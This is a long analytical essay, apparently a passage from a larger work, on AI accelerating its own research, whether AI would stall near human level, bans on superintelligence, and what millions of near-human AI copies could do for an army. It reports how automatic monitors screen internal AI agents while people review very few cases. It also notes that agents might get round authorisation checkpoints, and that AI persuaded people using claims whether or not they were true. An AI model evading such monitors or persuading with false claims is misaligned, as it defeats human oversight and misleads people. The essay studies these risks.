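Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. From past data they estimate that a 1 per cent increase in research effort makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient, which adds about 0.065 points to the index. The loop sustains itself only if that gain raises research effort by at least another 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent per full point.

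Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff surveyed for a 2026 report on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger. They also think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

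Their conclusion depends heavily on how quickly algorithms improve. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, an estimate published in 2024, but they also cite a 2026 estimate that it grows tenfold. With the tenfold figure, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point, which the loop would already pass if staff really were four times as productive. If staff were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4 per cent per point, and the loop would fall short under either estimate. To judge this, economists most need better information from inside the companies.

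Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, with people still supervising. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they took and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. It published only totals, so outsiders cannot see which tasks make up the 26 per cent or whether they are the ones that hold progress back.

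Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in its overall rate of progress. In connection with Mythos Preview, it estimated that a doubling would require productivity gains roughly ten times as large as the ones it saw. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that progress would double once staff worked about five times as fast, not forty. If overall progress rises as a fixed power of staff speed, a true fourfold gain in staff speed would make progress 1.3 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast, close to a doubling, by Redwood Research's. Both estimates start from the same survey of employees' opinions of their own productivity.

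OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, gives an unusually detailed account of how AI speeds up the company's own research. OpenAI says it has achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. A person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company admits it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

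*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how long agents work, not how useful their work is, so a day spent on a dead end counts as much as a day spent finding a better training method. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. That is better evidence that the agents are useful, because OpenAI could have used the chips for other work, but the share may have started out very small.

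Outside observers are more cautious than these numbers might suggest. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a great deal. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that the evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies, and that an explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance. Ord agrees on mathematical grounds, because whether growth runs away depends on how returns behave as progress continues, and a few months of growth at 10, 20 and then 30 per cent do not reveal that. A government that waits for proof before taking precautions may therefore act too late.

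### Forecasts

In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute, which combines hardware with the efficiency of algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 8 per cent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

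These forecasts differ less than they seem to, because an AI could build its successor without making progress three times as fast. Davidson gives a 40 per cent chance of three years of progress in the first four months, assuming AI has already automated the research. Multiplying that by Clark's 60 per cent gives 24 per cent, close to the experts' figure, though neither man combined the forecasts this way and the events do not match exactly.

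Forecasts of how much progress would accelerate vary even more. Transformer cites interviews with AI researchers that pointed to progress 2 to 20 times as fast, and says Davidson thinks capability could increase a thousandfold within a year.

METR's forecasters answered a year before Anthropic reported that Claude led a quarter of its research, so some of them might give higher numbers now. Clark had seen more of the evidence from the inside, but he helps run a company that is trying to automate its own research, which may have influenced his 60 per cent estimate.

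## Whether anything would stop AI near human level

In 2023, dr_s stipulated that AI reaches about human ability and stays there. If the research loop fades, AI improves more slowly, but that doesn't determine the level it ends up at. The slowdown could come when AI is no cleverer than a mouse or when it is far cleverer than any physicist, and diminishing returns alone give no reason to expect it near human ability.

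A forty-year slowdown would serve a ruler about as well as a limit, though it might not protect the ruler's heirs. People also mistake slowdowns for limits. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, although research spending had risen nearly fivefold since 2020. He takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains would shrink near the top whether or not AI was slowing down. A model that goes from 80 to 90 per cent halves its errors, and halving them again adds only five points. El Louadi's observation that no AI had shown sustained self-improvement by November 2025 is better supported, and it fits the later finding by Cunningham and colleagues that the self-improvement loop does not yet sustain itself.

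### Which ceilings have anything to do with people

Ord lists the ceilings that an intelligence explosion might hit. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Energy and matter are limited too, since the solar system has only one star. The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall well short of the best algorithm. Training data lack much information, especially what people can't put into words. The explosion may also stall early because of a weakness in the AI that began it.

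Most of these have no connection with human ability. A brain runs on 10 or 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, and neither constraint applies to a datacentre. It would be a coincidence if the limits of silicon fell at the level of a competent colonel. AI could stall early at that level, but it could also stall well below or well above it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that human intelligence is special but "by no means a limit". He expects that machines could think hundreds of times faster than people and hold far more in mind at once.

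Training data are the exception, because people wrote most of them. An AI that learns to predict human writing might never write anything better than people do. But it could still outdo any one person, because the data include the work of specialists in every field, and no single person has mastered all of it. Different people's mistakes can also cancel out. If five doctors each get 80 per cent of diagnoses right and make their mistakes independently, at least three of them are right in 94 per cent of cases. An AI that learned from all five and gave the majority's answer would therefore be right more often than any of them. It would gain nothing if they all made the same mistakes.

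An AI can also learn without human examples. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far better than any person at chess and Go by playing against itself. This worked because the rules determine who has won. Developers can likewise check many answers in mathematics and programming automatically, and much of AI's recent progress comes from training on such checks. Ord suspects that performance may level off where no check exists, and even unlimited computing power might not help.

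If people had to grade the AI's work, it could learn only what they could recognise as good, so their judgement would limit its ability. However, people can often recognise better work than they can produce. A general may see in a war game that a plan beats his own, although he would never have thought of it. The limit would therefore probably be somewhat above the graders' own ability. It would also be weaker where results eventually show how good the work was, as with a forecast or an advertising campaign.

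The best people may also already be close to the best possible result. No opponent, however intelligent, can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses. Chess once looked like another possible example to people who thought grandmasters played nearly perfectly.

### Chess and Go

According to research by Katja Grace, described in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs once lost to children even with a large head start. About twenty years later, in March 2016, a Go program beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. The final improvement looked sudden because six months earlier no program was known to have beaten a professional in a fair game. Grace found that Go programs had improved fairly gradually before then.

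In both games the human range was wide, and programs spent decades inside it before passing the best human players. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts AlphaZero at about 3,500 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results, and a grandmaster at about 2,500. A player rated *D* points higher than an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of the available game points, so AlphaZero's lead of about 1,000 gives it an expected score of about 99.7 per cent against a grandmaster.

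Elo ratings also show that the apparent pace of progress depends on the measure. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate. But as Ord explains, Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same history is exponential growth when measured by the odds of winning. Both descriptions are correct, and people who disagree about whether AI is slowing down may be using different scales.

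AlphaZero was far above human level, but it wasn't unbeatable either. The same post estimates that if it started without its queen, it would play at about 1,500 points and reliably lose to a grandmaster. A brilliant machine strategist with too few weapons may also lose to humans.

### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that human limitations are serious enough for AI to far outperform people in only a few real tasks. Many others involve a lot of chance, and trained people already do about as well as anyone could. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

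In forecasting, chance could keep AI near human level. The Brier score squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event really has a 70 per cent chance, a forecaster who says 70 per cent will score 0.21 on average, and one who says 60 per cent will score 0.22. A superintelligence couldn't average below 0.21, so it would barely beat a person who said 60 per cent. But nobody knows the true chance of a coup or an election result, so nobody knows how close the best human forecasters are to the lowest possible average score.

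The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In its spring tournament, ten professionals and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus reported that the bots almost caught up as a team, although nine of the professionals each outscored every bot. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that only four professionals did so in the summer round. In the scores below, zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

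| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to humans and AIs, and other AIs came second and fifth. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that humans took the top two places in the previous cup and an AI came third. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the cup does not necessarily attract the best humans and looks only about four months ahead. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds forecasting bots, thinks language models are now close to the best people,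 though he had written a year earlier that they couldn't compete.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far, since a team of trained people is still level with the machines. But the scores could also be level because AI is on its way past people. If people are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, the bots' score should stay around zero in 2027. If it climbs well above zero, the prediction was wrong. There may be some room for improvement, because more skilled forecasters can see further ahead. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

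Even at equal accuracy, machine forecasts are far cheaper and faster than human ones. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, a start-up, produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A ruler who wanted a daily estimate of each garrison's loyalty could not easily get one from human forecasters.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion much more directly than any earlier study. Most of the researchers were from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, and they first published the results in June. People in Britain rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped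 choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the researchers' estimates for individual persuaders, no human did better than the AI average. Coaching helped the debaters only slightly, even though they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

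Word for word, the AI was about as persuasive as a champion debater, and it won by saying more. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation closely predicted persuasion, and it mattered little whether those claims were true. The AI's result at human length and speed fits Narayanan and Kapoor's idea that people are close to the limit of how persuasive an argument can be, but outside the experiment an AI doesn't have to write so little or so slowly.

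In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence. The money was real, but many people are glad to give a few pence to a children's charity, so doing so hardly counts as acting against their interests. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions on persuasion and forecasting as already falsified or soon to be. That goes too far, because the persuasion prediction as they worded it remains untested, and a fair test would be hard to run ethically.

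The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. A political movement needs more lasting loyalty than that, but a plotter may need a garrison to believe for only one night that the coup has already succeeded.

### Mathematics, puzzles and research

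Mathematics gives the clearest case of AI passing quickly through much of the human range. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. At its launch in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5 per cent of the original 50 problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 and had then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated. Epoch had addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but faulty questions cannot explain most of the difference.

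Written proofs are a harder test because somebody has to read them. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours each to solve ten research problems without human help. Thirty experts then graded the anonymous answers. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36, while ProofCouncil, which an academic team built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reported that the best model had solved six or seven in June. The experts were less impressed by the writing and judged that only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately.

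ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how people and machines handle something new. Its small games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5 per cent. With the foundation's standard software for comparing models, Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent on 24 July and Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September. Astra scored 99.9 per cent the same day with software that included OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory.

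These tests can show AI reaching human level, but most can't show how far beyond it AI might go. People can already win the ARC games, and mathematicians had already solved the First Proof problems, in at most 12 pages each. Open problems are better evidence of how far AI might go, and de Neufville says he changed his mind about language models partly because they can solve important ones.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) points the other way. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A second model, tried on one of the papers, did no better. This fits Ord's suspicion, because a computer can check whether code runs but not whether a finding is worth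 having. However, the study covered only two papers, their authors may have been hard on rival answers to their own questions, and stronger models have since come out.

### Robots

Machines lag much further behind people at general physical work. Drone racing, which Aguirre counts among the things that AI does better than any human, is a narrow task that can be practised in a simulator and scored by time. No robot is publicly known to have the all-round manual ability of an ordinary infantryman, who can clear a jammed rifle, carry a casualty downstairs and get a generator running in the rain. People learn such skills by doing them and seldom write them down, so these skills are largely missing from the data used to train AI to write and program.

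Physical practice is also slow. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that make progress by testing ideas. When each test takes 100 times as long, as it might in a laboratory or on a firing range, even an agent that always picks the best available idea needs 902 units of time instead of about nine. Luuk builds part of this result into the model by letting intelligence affect only which idea an agent tests next. In practice, a clever engineer may also find a faster test, and robots can practise in simulation or share what each learns.

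This too is a reason to expect slow progress rather than a limit at human level. No law of mechanics makes the human hand the best possible one, and forklifts have long lifted more than people can. But it could leave an army with planning software far above human level and robots that are still clumsier than recruits.

### Human level as a band

Aguirre objects to the phrase "human-level AI" because it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks, and leaves out what machines already do better than anyone. Results from 2026 support him. Within a few months, AI out-argued champion debaters in text, matched professional forecasters and solved research problems in mathematics, but failed to satisfy the researchers who wrote two machine-learning papers. Human level is better thought of as a band that runs from near-human AI up to the edge of superintelligence.

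Test results may also overstate how far AI has moved along this band. In slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan observes that radiologists have kept their jobs, although nobody seems to have identified an ability at which they outperform AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. Commanding a battalion probably is too, since a good commander also notices things nobody has asked about.

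The upper edge of the band may matter more than the lower one. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual argument for catastrophe before criticising it. One version relies on exceptional intelligence, but another assumes only that minds "mildly beyond our own" could find destructive ideas. If such ideas exist, AI that stopped a little above the best humans would still give whoever commanded it, or have for itself, some of the powers that people usually associate with superintelligence.

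On this evidence, AI looks unlikely to hit a natural limit near human level across most intellectual work. Chance may keep it close to people at forecasting, and the lack of automatic checks may hold it back for some time in research judgement, politics and command. Politics and command matter a good deal to an army. Narayanan and Kapoor don't predict a general halt either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, and should, so that AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

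### A limit that people impose

Governments might stop AI near human level if neither nature nor engineering does. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The statement is a few lines long and leaves open how anyone would enforce the prohibition.

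Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, had proposed a method that March. He would ban AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people, and allow what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three. Governments would track the computing power that developers use to train and run models, and set hard caps on both uses. Developers of systems close to the banned combination would be strictly liable for any harm, and would have to show that a system was safe and controllable before building it. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps through that supply chain, partly with locks inside the chips.

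A fixed cap on computing power would not limit AI's abilities for long. If AI becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, as Tadepalli estimates, developers could get nearly 100 times as much from the same computing power after five years. Governments would have to lower the cap by 60 per cent a year to keep AI at the same level. Progress might slow under a cap, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments, but the regulator would still have to keep lowering it against the wishes of companies that had built to the old limit.

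Aguirre's other rules depend on what a system can do, so someone has to measure it. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show why this is hard. A regulator who drew the line at 80 per cent would have allowed the model with one set of software and banned it with the other. An army would have a strong incentive to have its systems tested with the software that produced lower scores.

Other proposals would only slow AI down. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for external evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Ord mentions speed limits on monthly gains in capability, and compulsory pauses when AI reaches set levels. Because gains compound, a limit of 10 per cent a month would still allow capability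 to grow threefold in a year and 300-fold in five. That would give courts and parliaments more time, but it wouldn't keep AI near human level.

None of this was close to becoming American law in the autumn of 2026. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

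Luuk thinks limiting intelligence is the wrong aim. He would instead restrict what AI systems know and what they are allowed to do, for instance by requiring separate authorisation for dangerous steps. In his simulation of purely digital work, such checkpoints cut a superintelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. The simulated agent can't get round the checkpoints, but a real one might. Luuk also concedes that the protection is weaker in purely digital work. For an automated force, his approach again raises the question of who gives the authorisation.

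### The enforcer

If a ban on superintelligence succeeds, AI will stay near human level because people keep it there, which would supply the reason that dr_s leaves open with "for whatever reason". Armies could still buy obedient machines, with all the dangers that the first camp fears. A guard robot can be highly autonomous without being broadly capable or especially clever, so Aguirre's definition might not cover it. A government could support a strict ban on superintelligence while automating its police.

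The ban would also need a powerful enforcer. It would have to know where the chips were, send inspectors into datacentres and shut down anyone who broke the rules. If it could lock chips remotely, and armies ran their machines on the same chips, it might be able to switch off an automated force. Whoever controlled the enforcer would then have some control over every army that depended on those chips. The enforcer might also argue that it needed better AI than everyone else to catch offenders, and it might be the only body able to approve that exception. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *AI as Normal Technology* that keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure and concentrates power.

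Governments could divide the enforcer's powers, for example by requiring three out of five states to agree before anyone locked a chip. That would make abuse harder, but three states could then protect one another when they broke the rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency already faces a version of this problem. It can report a violation, but it has no troops and relies on governments to respond, and they may have reasons to do nothing.

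A ban would fail as soon as one violator succeeded. If it had a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have a 55 per cent chance of lasting thirty years. At 5 per cent a year, the chance would be 21 per cent. Whoever broke through first would have an unusually large advantage, because everyone else's forces would still be near human level. The longer the ban had held, the more of those forces would probably be machines that a much cleverer AI could hack.

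## What large numbers of near-human systems could do

A limit on how capable each AI system can be, whether set by nature or by a government, doesn't stop anyone from running a million of them. Together they could do things that none of them could do alone, just as a shipyard full of engineers can build a submarine that no single engineer could.

### Speed, number and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could far surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and does intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people do things that other animals can't. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds. Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, give Bostrom's test for the collective kind, which is that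 the group as a whole must vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many very general fields. A limit near human level would rule out quality superintelligence, but the speed and collective kinds would remain possible.

When each step of a task depends on the one before, adding workers helps much less than making them faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one person would.

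Numbers can substitute for quality if somebody can recognise a good answer. Suppose one copy of an AI has a 1 per cent chance of finding a workable plan, and a war game reliably shows whether a plan works. Three hundred independent attempts then have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one workable plan (1 − 0.99^300). But if the AI is incapable of finding such a plan, a million attempts will produce nothing. Bostrom thought each kind of superintelligence could eventually develop the others, but a true limit on ability would prevent a large group of AIs from developing superintelligence of higher quality.

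Commenters on the reading-group post disagreed about how much additional researchers have helped science. One had used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably grown by about as much, so this commenter concluded that adding more now achieves almost nothing. Another replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and doubted that cutting science back to its eighteenth-century size would leave progress unchanged. The reply is persuasive, so extra researchers probably do help, though by less and less.

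### Three million copies

The chips used to train a model can also run it, so a developer that finishes training already has the hardware to run a great many copies. The inputs below are illustrative round numbers.

Suppose a developer trains a model using 5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The developer's chips therefore perform about 5.8 × 10^19 operations a second. A language model produces text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. Each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, meaning each stored number the model uses for that token. With 1 trillion active parameters, a token takes 2 × 10^12 operations, so the chips can produce about 29 million tokens a second. If each copy of the model produces 10 tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, the developer can run about 3 million copies.

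| Assumption changed | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 million |
| Chips work a third as efficiently as in training | 960,000 |
| Each copy needs 100 tokens a second because it reasons at greater length | 290,000 |
| Both of these | 96,000 |
| The model has 100 billion active parameters instead of 1 trillion | 29 million |

The less efficient cases are realistic, because chips that generate text often wait for data from memory, and current models do much of their work by reasoning at length before they answer. But copies don't sleep, so 3 million of them working 168 hours a week put in as many hours as more than 12 million people working 40. The 3 million estimate is near the bottom of the range that Davidson and colleagues reached by comparing chips with brains.

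The number of copies would probably rise above 3 million. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to run a model of given ability falls about tenfold. Together these trends would support 25 times as many copies each year, so 3 million would become 75 million after one year and nearly 2 billion after two. With the slower efficiency gain that Tadepalli uses, 2.5-fold a year, 3 million would still become about 19 million after one year. A ceiling on ability might speed up this growth for a while, because researchers who could no longer make AI more capable would have a strong reason to make it run on less computing power.

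### Work that doesn't divide

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On financial analysis, where agents could investigate different sources at the same time, teams with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than one agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every type of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team divided these steps among three agents, although the one that did the crafting could have done them all.

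These losses arose partly because Kim and colleagues gave a team and a single agent the same total computing budget, so each team member had less to work with. That is the right test for a company deciding how to spend a fixed sum. It is less relevant to a commander who gets 3 million copies along with the chips to run them, since the commander can assign one copy to a sequential job and put the rest on other jobs.

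### The cost of coordination

Three million copies can't all talk to one another, because *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which here comes to 4.5 trillion. Adding agents can cause problems even in small groups. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that token use rose with the square of the number of agents, while performance improved at first and then declined. One model's accuracy on logical reasoning fell by 27 per cent as the group grew from one agent to eight. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) lists several studies in which performance peaked or levelled off at three to five agents. It also lists a system of more than a thousand agents whose performance kept growing, but only logarithmically, so that going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds only as much as going from 10 to 100.

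Armies deal with this through a chain of command. If every supervisor has ten subordinates, seven levels are enough for 3 million copies. The commander can send every copy the same written order word for word, which no human army can do by word of mouth. Reports going up still have to be summarised. If each level preserves the important point 95 per cent of the time, the point reaches the commander in 70 per cent of cases.

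A hierarchy may suit current AI well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools that take a defined request and return a defined result, but have trouble dealing with one another as long-lived equals with their own goals. Kim and colleagues likewise found that errors created about 17 times as much extra work when agents worked separately without anyone comparing their results, and about 4 times as much when a coordinator checked them. But teams failed at most about 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

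Copies of one model might also cooperate better than people do. The LessWrong post *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that any copy can understand what another has written, and that developers can give all of them the same additional training. A commenter objected that a million copies trained separately for different jobs would not merge into one system that was good at all of them. The commenter also mentioned sometimes being unable to understand their own code from the night before, which suggests that copies might not always understand each other's work.

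### Copies that make the same mistake

Majority votes improve decisions only if the voters make different mistakes. If the answers of *N* agents have an average correlation of *ρ*, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they are identical, they are worth as much as

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. With *ρ* at 0.8, 30 agents are worth 1.24 independent answers and 3 million are worth 1.25. No number of agents can get past 1/*ρ* while the correlation stays the same.

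*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured how many independent answers teams of up to 30 agents were worth. When all the agents debated, 30 were worth between 1.2 and 1.8 independent answers, depending on the subject. Debate lowered the number on difficult arithmetic because agents adopted one another's answers. Without debate, 30 agents were worth about six. Only teams that mixed different models exceeded the limit on independent answers. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) similarly finds that two diverse agents can match or beat 16 identical ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna worked mostly with small open models, and the correlation between agents' answers may be different in the largest models.

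For an army, the result applies to decisions but not to labour. Three million identical sentries can watch 3 million doors even if they all think alike, though a disguise that gets past one would probably get past them all. But 3 million identical advisers may be hardly better than one at judging whether the enemy is bluffing.

### Waiting for the world

Physical tests take time no matter how many agents there are, and experiments on AI need chips that the agents also use. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect abundant AI labour to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development or high-energy physics.

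OpenAI's October 2026 study, *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*, describes how the company and its partners gave data from millions of brain cells to thousands of agents at once. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*, each agent studied the effect of disrupting one gene in mice, and together they finished in 32 minutes work that the team thought would take people months to a year. A single agent given the largest workload cited 11 references, while the group cited more than 700. Experts who didn't know which system had written which report preferred the group's 75 per cent of the time. Scientists still have to test the resulting leads in the laboratory at the usual pace.

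### Large groups at work

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Automatic monitors checked every action and blocked one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. People therefore reviewed a tiny fraction of the agents' work, and 3 million agents working at the same rate would produce a hundred times as much.

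It is harder to establish how much these agents add. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is a large change for a company, but small relative to the addition of tens of thousands of workers, and the agents may not account for all of it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46 per cent of such tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Work that looked finished sometimes needed substantial correction, and while that remains true, each additional agent also creates more work for people.

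Another trial gave agents more independence. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian report, describes nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories that wrote 936 papers in 12 weeks and started their own peer-reviewed journal. People chose the general directions and budgets. Two AI judges rated a sample of the papers above comparable human papers for experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) but below them for novelty (7.05 against 7.45). AI judges may favour the way AI writes, which could have inflated the rigour score. Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ* adds that running the code to check important criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. The agents could apparently correct many errors when they had data to check against, which is a better sign than agreement among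 them.

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, concludes from such evidence that adding agents solves more problems in less time but does little to make harder problems solvable. He contrasts this with forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Davidson and Eth assume that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, and Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. At OpenAI, tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold, but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. A shortage of chips may explain part of that gap.

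OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, is the most impressive evidence on the other side. About 10,000 agents worked on it during an 88-hour run, or roughly 100 years of continuous work by one agent. Naam replies that we can't tell from the number of agents what the additional ones contributed. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the run with 100 agents and with 1,000.

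How much a large number of copies could do depends on how output grows with their number. If it grows in proportion, 3 million copies do 3 million times as much work as one. If it grows as the square root, they do about 1,700 times as much, and if it grows as the fifth root, only about 20 times. Output from guarding doors probably grows nearly in proportion, while output from choosing a strategy may grow more like the fifth root.

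### What numbers do for a commander

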